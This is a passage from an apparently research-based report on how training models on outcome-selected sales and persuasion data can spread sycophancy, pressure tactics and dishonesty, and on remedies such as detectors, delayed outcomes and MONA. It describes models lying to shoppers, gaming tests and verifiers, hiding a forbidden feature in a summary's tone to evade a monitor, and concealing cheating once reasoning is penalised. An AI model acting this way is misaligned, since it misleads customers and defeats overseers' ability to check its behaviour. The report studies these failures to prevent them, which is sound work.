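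One reason may be that developers fine-tune models to sound warm, as the developer of the support assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models made more errors, especially when the user stated a false belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with reinforcement learning. In a small Llama model, grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with instructions that played those values down.

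Plain imitation can therefore produce a flattering model, but Yang and colleagues' results don't show that human conversations caused the flattery. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human ratings may have influenced the small models indirectly. The study also didn't compare fine-tuning on well-rated text with fine-tuning on a random sample.

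### Human replies chosen by votes

Yang and colleagues also examined human text that people had chosen. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing. They then measured how strongly this pattern appeared when each model processed about 1,000 pairs of human replies from Reddit. In each pair, voters had given one reply at least twice the score of the other.

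The more popular reply scored higher for sycophancy in about 52% of pairs, where 50% would mean no connection with votes. The average difference was small but statistically significant. If the measure is right, keeping the popular replies would make the data only slightly more flattering. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on those replies.

However, the sycophancy measure may partly detect a pleasant tone, and it could miss flattery that a customer would notice. In two of the three models, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of school maths problems, which don't seem flattering. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring texts often contained named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

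In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues compared models' replies to general requests for advice with human advice from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. The human advisers endorsed 39% of the actions described in the requests, and the models endorsed such actions 48% more often. The human advice was therefore less flattering than the models' replies, even after readers had selected it. Fine-tuning one of those models on the human advice might reduce flattery, even if Reddit voters slightly favoured the more flattering replies.

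Most of Reddit's voters are bystanders, though. They can enjoy a blunt reply to somebody else, and on the forum about bad behaviour they readily tell people they were wrong. On ChangeMyView, the person who receives the reply awards the delta, but only for changing their mind, which simple agreement can't do. The mattress firm's ratings would come from customers judging what sellers had said about the customers' own choices, and sellers have more reason to please customers than strangers on Reddit have to please each other. Reddit votes could therefore understate how much selecting sales chats by rating teaches flattery.

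### Where the inference from preference training is weak

In preference training, a model can learn from differences between preferred and rejected replies that nobody notices. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preferred replies agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%, yet a model trained on these pairs became more sycophantic. Different models had written the two sets of replies, and the trained model seems to have learned from many slight differences between them. Filtered imitation uses no rejected replies, so it can't learn from such contrasts, but it can still copy a flattering style from the replies it keeps.

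A model trained on one round of filtered human chats also mostly reproduces what the staff already did, so results like the false booking confirmations are weak evidence of how much flattery that round would add.

A brief search found no experiment that compared a model fine-tuned on highly rated human chats with one fine-tuned on random chats. Researchers would need about 390 test conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in praise from 50% to 60%, as in the mattress example. For the same chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 52%, they would need about 9,800 with each model.

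## Does learned persuasion spread to situations outside the training data?

A model fine-tuned on sales chats will also be used by people who aren't buying anything. If a customer asks how to wash a mattress cover, the model might try to sell them a new mattress. It might even argue for harmful claims that no seller in its training data made. The lift formula can't predict either behaviour, because it describes only the kinds of conversation in the data.

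In experiments, models trained on persuasive text have behaved differently on new topics and in new roles. But none of those experiments compared these changes between a model trained on successful persuasion and one trained on a random sample, so they can't show whether selecting by outcome adds to them.

### Truthful arguments about harmless topics

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took Anthropic's dataset of human and Claude arguments and removed the 280 deceptive ones, which left 1,014 arguments about 56 harmless claims. They turned each claim into a user message and each argument into the reply, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on these pairs.

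The test used 600 claims from an existing benchmark, without the benchmark's usual instruction to persuade. A language model judged whether each first reply was an attempt to persuade a simulated user who doubted the claim.

| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% |
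| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

In the remaining category, harmless factual claims, the rate started at 91% and also rose.

One of the plainly harmful claims recommended kidnapping and torturing someone's relative. The original model agreed with the user that this was wrong, but the fine-tuned model replied that "there may be situations where such extreme measures are necessary".

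If each category has about 100 claims, the rise on conspiracy theories is far too large to be due to chance. The rise on plainly harmful claims comes from about four replies. That rise and the result on control of AI could both be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues tested one model, trained once on this dataset. They measured attempts at persuasion, which might not change a real person's mind. Their simulated users always began by disputing a claim, which invites an argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model would treat a customer who only wants to wash a mattress cover.

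### More argumentative or more malicious?

The original model usually gave a balanced answer, whereas the fine-tuned model often took a side. For example, when a user saw little difference between freshly squeezed and bottled juice, the fine-tuned model argued that fresh juice was far better. Sometimes it argued against the claim in question, and the measure didn't count those replies. This could explain why the rate for controversial issues barely changed.

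Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same original model on openly malicious replies, and that version argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims but only 6% of the harmless factual ones. The model trained on honest arguments became more willing to argue for both harmless facts and conspiracy theories, so it seems to have become more argumentative in general without turning malicious. A confident case for a conspiracy theory may still mislead a user, whether or not the model is malicious.

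The experiment lacks a control that would show whether persuasion was the cause. Every training reply was a one-sided essay, so the model may just have stopped giving both sides. Researchers could test this by training another copy on equally one-sided text that was not written or selected to persuade, such as restaurant reviews. If that copy argued for conspiracy theories just as often, one-sidedness would be the better explanation. A third copy, trained on balanced discussions of the same 56 claims, would show how much fine-tuning itself changes the model.

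### Learning to ask without learning to refuse

Training on persuasion can also make a model easier to persuade. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader. It then tested the model in both roles of a negotiation in which one model asks another for money. The second model holds $100 and has instructions to keep as much as it can.

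As the holder, the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% of its money, compared with 12.4% for the original. The chance of it giving something in its first reply rose from 14% to 71%. As the asker, it improved much less. Half of the original model's games in that role ended immediately because of technical failures. In the others, the original must have raised about 18% of the money on average, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model.

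Sadab and colleagues suggest that the model lost the ability to refuse because its training dialogues contained almost no refusals. They didn't train a control model on dialogues with refusals, and they ran the two versions on different systems, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also don't describe the dialogues as selected by outcome.

An outcome filter could create a similar gap. If the mattress firm keeps only chats that ended in a sale, it discards those in which a seller told a customer that nothing in the range would suit them. The remaining chats would rarely show a seller advising against buying. They might also contain few refusals to give a discount, if customers who are refused one tend to leave. A model trained on these chats could push customers to buy mattresses that don't suit them and agree to discounts too readily.

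### Emergent misalignment

"Emergent misalignment" is harmful behaviour that appears across many subjects after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on a set of 48 that they had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the code in the training examples as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter. Training on many sales chats with false deadlines might have a similar effect, because the bad purpose is also obvious there, while training on honest advice should not.

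Fine-tuning on data without malicious content can also lead models to give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research by Gupta and colleagues, describes models fine-tuned on two such datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and one with scatological answers. Of their coherent replies to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. If a model trained on sales chats gave a few per cent of misaligned answers, researchers therefore couldn't assume that the sellers' dishonesty was responsible.

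One proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies patterns of internal activity shared across four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no such fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

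Chang and colleagues tested persuasion in a similar way, adding patterns for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it ran. The model took on those traits but didn't consistently try to persuade people more often. A pattern built from examples of persuasion didn't reliably increase its attempts either. Persuasion may therefore spread by a different mechanism, or the two teams may have got different results because they used different patterns.

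### How large is the effect in current models?

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the share of the possible increase that occurred. If a behaviour rises from 20% to 40% of replies, it has risen by 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the score is 0.25.

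| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The other four models had overall scores between 0.197 and 0.236. Deception rose in every model, but the models already gave deceptive answers on these tests 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. If Gemma-4 started at 50%, its score of 0.425 would mean an increase of about 21 percentage points.

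For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and misalignment hardly changed. The bad answers therefore caused the spread in these experiments.

The differences between models are less certain, because the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8 may have appeared immune because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

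Other studies have found weaker or less stable effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models in that study were more severely affected, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The models generally learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so the amount of training may be part of the cause. A firm that keeps training its sales model after its technique has stopped improving might increase the risk for no benefit.

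Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model recovered after about 40 examples of safe advice and then seemed to resist a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Length could also confound studies of outcome filters, because successful conversations can differ in length from the rest. On ChangeMyView, for instance, the winning arguments were longer.

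### Models that learn to game a test

Research on reward hacking is closer to the case of optimising for sales. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tricking the program that checks its code. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning became more misaligned on other tests, unless the researchers changed the training instructions or made the task harder to game. These results are averages over four or five training runs in each setting.

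If a sales model discovers during reinforcement learning that false deadlines earn reward without helping the customer, it might become less honest in other situations too. This concern applies mainly to training against a learned score, because a model trained with a single pass over human chats doesn't discover tricks this way, and most of the chats may not contain any.

Optimisation doesn't always make bad behaviour spread. The models that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated only the few simulated users who rewarded manipulation. But the training also included the other users, which gave the models a reason to behave well with them. A model trained only on sales conversations would have no such reason to behave well when handling refunds or medical questions.

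### Does selecting by outcome add to the spread?

Persuasive training data can change a model's behaviour on new subjects, whether or not anyone selected the data by outcome.

Dalmiere and colleagues came closest to testing whether selection makes the change larger. Fine-tuning on the Anthropic arguments made their model more persuasive on new topics, including American political issues such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The preference training that followed did not detectably increase its persuasiveness further. But they had instructed the model to be persuasive, so their experiment didn't test whether selection makes a model persuade people unasked.

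Sadab and colleagues also trained a small model on selected transcripts, and their results show how easy it is to mistake imitation for an effect of selection. To teach the model to keep its money, they trained it on games in which two strong models had given none away. The share of its money that it lost fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. However, the filter had removed only two of the strong models' 140 games, so almost all of the improvement must have come from copying better players.

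They taught another copy to ask for money, this time leaving out 57 of the 140 games because the asker had raised nothing in them. The share of the holder's money it raised went up from 43.6% to 68.0%. Selection could have contributed more here, but they didn't train a copy on all 140 games for comparison. They also tested both copies only in the game the copies were trained to play.

The sales evidence also doesn't establish whether learned persuasion spreads to new situations, because Tannenbaum reports no test of whether Javo tried to persuade people who had asked for neutral information.

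Researchers could run an inexpensive first test with the Anthropic dataset, which records how much each argument changed its readers' views. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on the most effective honest arguments and another on a random sample of honest arguments, using the same number of arguments of similar length for each. They could then give both copies the claims that Chang and colleagues used, along with ordinary requests for help. If the copy trained on random arguments argued for 59% of conspiracy theories, they would need about 360 independent replies from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 69% in the other copy. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two copies trained on the same data can behave differently by chance.

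## What reduces the risk?

The mattress firm can reduce dishonesty in its training data somewhat by waiting to see which sales last, and much more by removing chats in which sellers behaved badly. Both checks work best on a single pass over human conversations. If the firm keeps retraining the model on the model's own successes, any tactic the checks miss can spread.

### Waiting for a better outcome

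The firm could select only chats with customers who kept the mattress, made no complaint, were still satisfied weeks later or came back to buy again. Each outcome would expose different tactics.

| Outcome | Tactics it would catch | Tactics it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales net of returns and cancellations | False deadlines and other pressure that buyers soon regret | Lies that come to light after the returns period, and pressure on people who find returns too much trouble |
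| Complaints | Broken promises and persistence after a refusal | Flattery, and anything done to customers who leave without writing |
| Satisfaction weeks later | Praise for an unsuitable choice, hidden costs | A false guarantee on a mattress that hasn't broken yet |
| Repeat purchase | Anything that costs the firm a customer's trust | Most tactics, if people buy the product once in ten years |

Even together, these outcomes don't reveal a lie that the customer never discovers. Suppose sellers give a false guarantee in 10% of chats and make a sale in 30% of those, compared with 20% of the others. If one deceived buyer in ten finds out and returns the mattress, and nobody else returns theirs, the false guarantee appears in 13.0% of the chats with lasting sales. That is only slightly less than the 14.3% the firm would get if it didn't wait for returns.

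Early ratings can differ sharply from later results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise simulated shoppers, who chose one of three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full product details. A shopper's benefit was −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $800 for a television when a $400 one would have met their needs scored 0.5.

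When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the chat, reinforcement learning steadily raised its ratings, but the shoppers' average benefit fell below zero. One model told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, although none did. When shoppers saw a simulated result of their purchase before rating the chatbot, both ratings and benefit rose. Human participants in an online study also did better with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

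Liang and colleagues explain that an early rating depends on what the customer expects from the product, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. But the chatbot can't change how the television works at home. The mattress firm could use real returns instead of simulated results. But a customer who overpaid might never learn that a cheaper mattress would have suited them, so returns wouldn't reflect some of the harm that Liang and colleagues measured.

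There is less evidence from real products. In one case, users' quick reactions to a GPT-4o update were favourable, but OpenAI soon withdrew it. Two retail trials did not find that early gains were later reversed. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after his trial ended, and Javo still earned more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent or no agent. He also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% without worsening returns or ratings. Neither trial deliberately included a manipulative agent, so they can't show whether returns would have revealed one.

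A small rise in returns is also easy to overlook. Tannenbaum's safety limit allowed the return rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points. If an agent pressured a tenth of its buyers and this doubled their return rate from 4% to 8%, the overall rate would rise only to 4.4%, which is within the limit. Satisfaction surveys are limited in a different way because most people don't answer them. In Tannenbaum's comparison of Javo with human staff, only about 9,600 of the 93,000 people who had chatted rated their satisfaction.

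### Judging how the seller behaved

Process-based filtering selects demonstrations by what the seller wrote, regardless of what the customer did next. The firm first writes a rubric of questions that a reader can answer about a single turn. Did the seller mention a deadline, and does the price list confirm it? Did the seller repeat the offer after a clear refusal? Did the seller make a claim about personal experience that would be false if a model wrote it?

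Next, people label a few hundred chats turn by turn, and the firm trains or instructs a model to label the rest. The firm then drops each chat that contains a flagged turn, or removes only that turn. Dropping the whole chat is simpler but loses the seller's good answers. To remove one turn, the firm can keep it in the transcript as context without training the model to reproduce it. Later turns may still depend on it, though. If a seller invents a deadline and later writes "You're just in time!", the second message would look innocent on its own.

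Finally, the firm compares the model's labels with human labels that weren't used to build the detector. Tannenbaum did this for ordinary sales behaviour, such as asking about needs before recommending a product. Over 600 conversations, the model's agreement with human coders was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Manipulation is harder for people to label, as the two people who labelled tactics for Shen and colleagues found.

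In the first mattress example, 2,100 of the 10,000 chats ended in a sale, and sellers used pressure in 300 of those. Suppose a detector removes 80% of the chats with pressure and 5% of the honest ones. That leaves 60 successful chats with pressure and 1,710 without, so pressure falls from 14.3% of the selected chats to 3.4%. A model that copied the remaining chats faithfully would sell in 20.3% of its conversations, compared with 21.4% without the detector.

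The firm gets the same result if it runs the detector before selecting by outcome. The detector would leave 200 of the 1,000 chats with pressure, including 60 sales, and 8,550 of the 9,000 others, including 1,710 sales. Filtering after selection takes less work because the firm has to check only 2,100 chats instead of 10,000. Filtering first also gives the firm labels on the failed chats, which it can use to measure how often each tactic works and to improve the detector. The firm can get much of that benefit by labelling all the sales and a random sample of the failures.

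All of this assumes that the detector works equally well on successful and failed chats. It may miss more pressure in successful chats, because clumsy pressure is easier both to spot and to resist. Suppose the detector still catches 80% of pressure overall, but only 60% in chats that ended in a sale. Pressure would then make up 6.6% of the filtered data, almost twice as much as the firm expected. The firm should therefore measure the detector's accuracy on successful chats, since the model will copy those.

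### How accurate are the detectors?

Current detectors are useful but make many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained several to recognise when a chatbot with a sales goal exploited something the customer had disclosed. Their best fine-tuned detector used RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model. It was 81.5% accurate when given both the customer's message and the reply, and 78.8% accurate when given only the reply. A simple statistical model of the words in the reply was 63.7% accurate.

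If these detectors made errors equally often on pressured and honest chats, filtering with the best one would leave pressure in 3.6% of the remaining selected mattress chats. It would also discard 333 of the 1,800 honest sales. The simple word model would leave pressure in 8.7% and discard 653 honest sales. A firm can usually adjust a detector to discard fewer honest chats, but the detector will then miss more of the pressured ones.

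These detectors were trained on chatbots' replies, and salespeople write differently. Shen and colleagues point out that earlier work on detecting manipulation mostly used simulated conversations or debates, which may not prepare detectors for everyday requests. *CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies across 1,000 conversation scenarios. It uses an AI judge but warns that identifying covert manipulation is partly subjective. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was also much less reliable on difficult cases.

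### The pressure that a detector never catches

A detector that catches 80% of pressure might miss a random fifth of it, or always miss one particular kind. These two cases look almost the same after one round of selection, but they lead to opposite results if the firm then retrains the model on its own successful chats.

Suppose the detector recognises every false deadline but labels a subtler tactic, such as hinting that careful parents don't wait, as honest. This tactic accounts for a fifth of the pressure, or 2% of all chats, and sells as well as other pressure. The table shows the share of chats with pressure after each round, if each model copies its data perfectly and customers don't change.

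| Rounds of selection | No detector | Detector misses a random fifth | Detector always misses one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 45.8% | under 0.1% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 86.5% | under 0.1% | 56.2% |

If the detector misses pressure at random, each round removes most of the pressure that remains. If it always misses the same subtler tactic, the first round removes all the false deadlines, but that tactic grows from 2% of chats to about 14% after five rounds and 56% after ten. The detector would report no problem throughout. Real detectors probably lie between these cases, with some kinds of pressure harder to catch than others.

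The firm can't discover such a blind spot by studying the detector's records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker, called a verifier, marks each response right or wrong. Scores can rise while a growing share of responses exploit the verifier's errors. In the paper's analysis, even a monitor that can see every prompt, response and label, as well as the model's internal parameters, can't tell which accepted responses are correct, because the same records are consistent with different sets of correct responses.

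The remedy is to have people who haven't seen the detector's labels read a random sample of the chats it accepted in each round. If 3.4% of the accepted chats contained pressure, readers would expect to find about 17 in a sample of 500, which would put the rate between roughly 2% and 5%. If most of those chats used the same tactic, the firm could add it to the rubric. This only works if the readers recognise the tactic themselves.

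### Rewarding steps instead of results

Researchers who train models to reason have faced a similar problem because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022) proposed process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied it further. For a sales model, a supervisor would score each turn for honesty and usefulness. Process-based filtering uses these scores to choose examples, while process supervision in reinforcement learning uses them as the reward.

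A model can learn more from a good step-by-step score than from the final result. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to name the features that determined a decision. Two training runs with an exact check of its explanations raised the average score from 0.731 to 0.871 on cases it had not seen. Training on outcomes alone gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, and its score fell slightly to 0.714.

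The benefit depended on how good the check was. One weaker check tested only whether the named features were enough to explain the decision. The model learned to pass it by listing eight features when three would have been enough, which didn't improve the explanation. Similarly, if a sales supervisor rewarded every turn that contained a question about the customer's needs, the model might learn to ask pointless questions.

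Even a careful supervisor can miss a plan spread over several turns. Suppose a sales model asks early on what worries the customer about their back. The question looks like good service. When the customer later hesitates over the price, the model uses the answer to frighten them into buying. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the early question because it made the later pressure more effective.

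Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

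The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. In the mattress example, the overseer would approve of the early question if it seemed likely to help the firm find a suitable bed. The question would get no extra reward for a sale five turns later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.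 With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan test, an unchanging copy of the model made the final decision, and the researchers calculated approval by scoring that decision. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone.

This is in tension with Liang and colleagues' advice to collect feedback after the result is known. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight can reward harmful multi-step plans, and they prefer an overseer's foresight for future, highly capable systems. Liang and colleagues were addressing chatbots that please users with false statements, which hindsight exposes. For one pass over human sales chats, delayed outcomes seem the better choice because no model is searching for ways to exploit them. Farquhar and colleagues' objection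 becomes more serious if the firm uses returns or repeat purchases as a reward in reinforcement learning.

MONA also can't prevent manipulation that takes only one turn. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If the overseer likes a flattering reply, MONA rewards it just as other methods would. They also expect models trained with MONA to earn less of the measured reward, since a model can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. They therefore considered MONA unnecessary for early 2025 systems and recommended closer monitoring first.

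Much of the performance lost with MONA is due to the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to one of the original tests, a small grid game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games with ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

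Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with ones that had learned from examples. His best agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time and usually failed at the task. It may not have learned enough to cheat, because his training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

### Are clean final answers enough?

Removing all bad outputs from the training data doesn't always remove the tendency that produced them. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tested this on programming problems in which one of the supplied test cases was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one.

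The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the same model on these honest examples, without the instruction that encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training.

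The reasoning that came before the solutions probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though the program that followed was honest. When the researchers kept the cheating instruction in the training examples, cheating fell as expected. When they trained other OpenAI models on the same data, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. Every model cheated more when the instruction was left out of training than when it was kept in.

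The experiment used a small dataset and one type of task, and the researchers didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning. They also doubt that their finding explains why leading models cheat today. The mattress firm's risk is probably greatest when it trains on a model's own sales chats that include the model's private reasoning. El and Zou trained on such reasoning together with the winning pitches. Human chats don't record what the seller was thinking, but a sales manager's instruction to close every deal that day may still affect the tone of chats that pass the rubric.

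Penalising suspicious reasoning can make matters worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

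If those signs tracked the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. The run was small and separate from any production model. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty probably suppressed them. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in cheating, which may have come from further training.

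A pressure detector could fail the same way if the firm used it as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The model might stop writing "only today" and learn to imply the deadline instead. Filtering old human chats doesn't create this incentive, because the sellers wrote them before the detector existed. A firm that uses a detector in training should keep a second detector, or a team of human readers, for testing only.

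### Changing the training data or instructions

The mattress figures allow a direct comparison of several kinds of training data. The third row uses the earlier assumption that 20% of pressured buyers and 5% of other buyers return the mattress. The detector catches 80% of the chats that use pressure and drops 5% of honest chats.

| Training data | Model's chats with pressure | Chats ending in a sale |
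|---|---|---|
| All chats | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| Sales only | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| Sales that the customer kept | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| Sales plus half of the failures | 10.7% | 21.1% |
| Sales that pass the detector | 3.4% | 20.3% |
| All chats that pass the detector | 2.3% | 20.2% |

Weaker selection, such as adding half of the failures, cancels most of the increase in pressure, but it can't bring pressure below the sellers' own level of 10%. It also selects less strongly for useful skills, an effect the table doesn't show. The detector removes far more pressure, and once the firm has one, selecting by outcome makes little difference to how much pressure remains.

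Some evidence for weaker selection comes from work on choosing among a model's drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method that usually picks a high-scoring draft but leaves some of the choice to chance. With a well-chosen setting, the method matched the best quality that ordinary selection reached and largely avoided the decline that followed when selection became too strong. It didn't help when the score was misleading from the start, because any selection then reduced quality. Noisy labels made the problem worse, which matters for sales because an individual purchase depends heavily on luck.

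The firm could also add examples of restraint, such as sellers who accept a refusal or tell a customer that nothing in the range will suit them. Adding 210 such chats to the 2,100 sales would reduce the share of chats with pressure only from 14.3% to 13.0%. The examples can help more if they show the moments when sellers usually apply pressure, because the model then learns what to do when a customer says no. With its constraint examples, Javo did only slightly worse in simulated selling and followed rules much better.

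*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* similarly concludes that supervised fine-tuning is a powerful way to shape Gemini's behaviour. The main weakness of added examples is that they may not cover enough situations. A model that has learned to accept a clear "no" may still press someone who writes "maybe next month". Too many examples of restraint may also stop the model from recommending anything, so the firm should test whether it still gives useful advice to people who want to buy.

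Another option is to train on failures as well as successes and label each chat by both its result and the seller's behaviour. The firm would then ask the model for "sold, no pressure". A model that learned the labels perfectly would use pressure in 3.4% of its chats, the same as with filtering, and the firm wouldn't have to discard any data. But the model would also have learned how to pressure customers, and would do so in about 73% of its chats if someone asked it for "sold, pressure". It might also ignore the labels, as the StarCraft agents seemed to do when their developers asked them to win.

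Labels tell the model which behaviour to produce, while instructions during training can stop a bad habit from spreading to other situations. The firm might put "In this exercise, use any tactic that closes the sale" before training chats that contain pressure, and leave that sentence out when the model serves customers. The model should then be less likely to treat pressure as its normal behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, changing the training instructions prevented models that had learned to cheat from becoming more misaligned on other tests.

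Azarbal, who ran the experiment on perfect labels, describes a related method called recontextualization. The developer tells a model to behave well, collects its responses, and then trains it to give the same responses after an instruction that tolerates bad behaviour. This reverses the set-up that made GPT-4o-mini cheat more often. For a sales model, the developer could ask for honest pitches and then train the model to write them even when told that only the sale matters.

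Training instructions are easy to adopt because the firm can keep all its data. Their main weakness is that the model may keep the skill they were meant to contain. A model trained to press customers only when told to could do so again if a shop owner wrote a similar instruction. None of these tests used sales chats, so the effect there is unknown. *Steering RL Training* offers a useful standard for testing them, comparing each remedy with a model trained in an environment with no loophole to exploit. For the mattress firm, the comparison would be a model trained on chats from which people had removed all the pressure by hand.

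### Testing each kind of customer separately

An average can hide the failure of any remedy, as it did in the example with hesitant and ready customers, so an auditor has to split the results by type of customer.

Jiang and colleagues found that, for each vulnerability they tested, open and closed models used the same tactic most often. An auditor could start with the tactic most often aimed at anxious customers, for example, and check whether it became more common after training. The main weakness of this approach is that the auditor has to think of the right groups. A model might target recently bereaved customers, and an audit that sorted people by age and income would miss it.

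Splitting the audit doesn't reduce sales, but it takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in pressure from 40% to 50%, the firm would need about 390 test conversations with hesitant customers before training and another 390 after. If it found a rise, it could focus its most careful reading on the chats that caused it. In the two-customer example, those are the 600 chats, out of 3,100 that ended in a sale, in which a hesitant customer bought a mattress.
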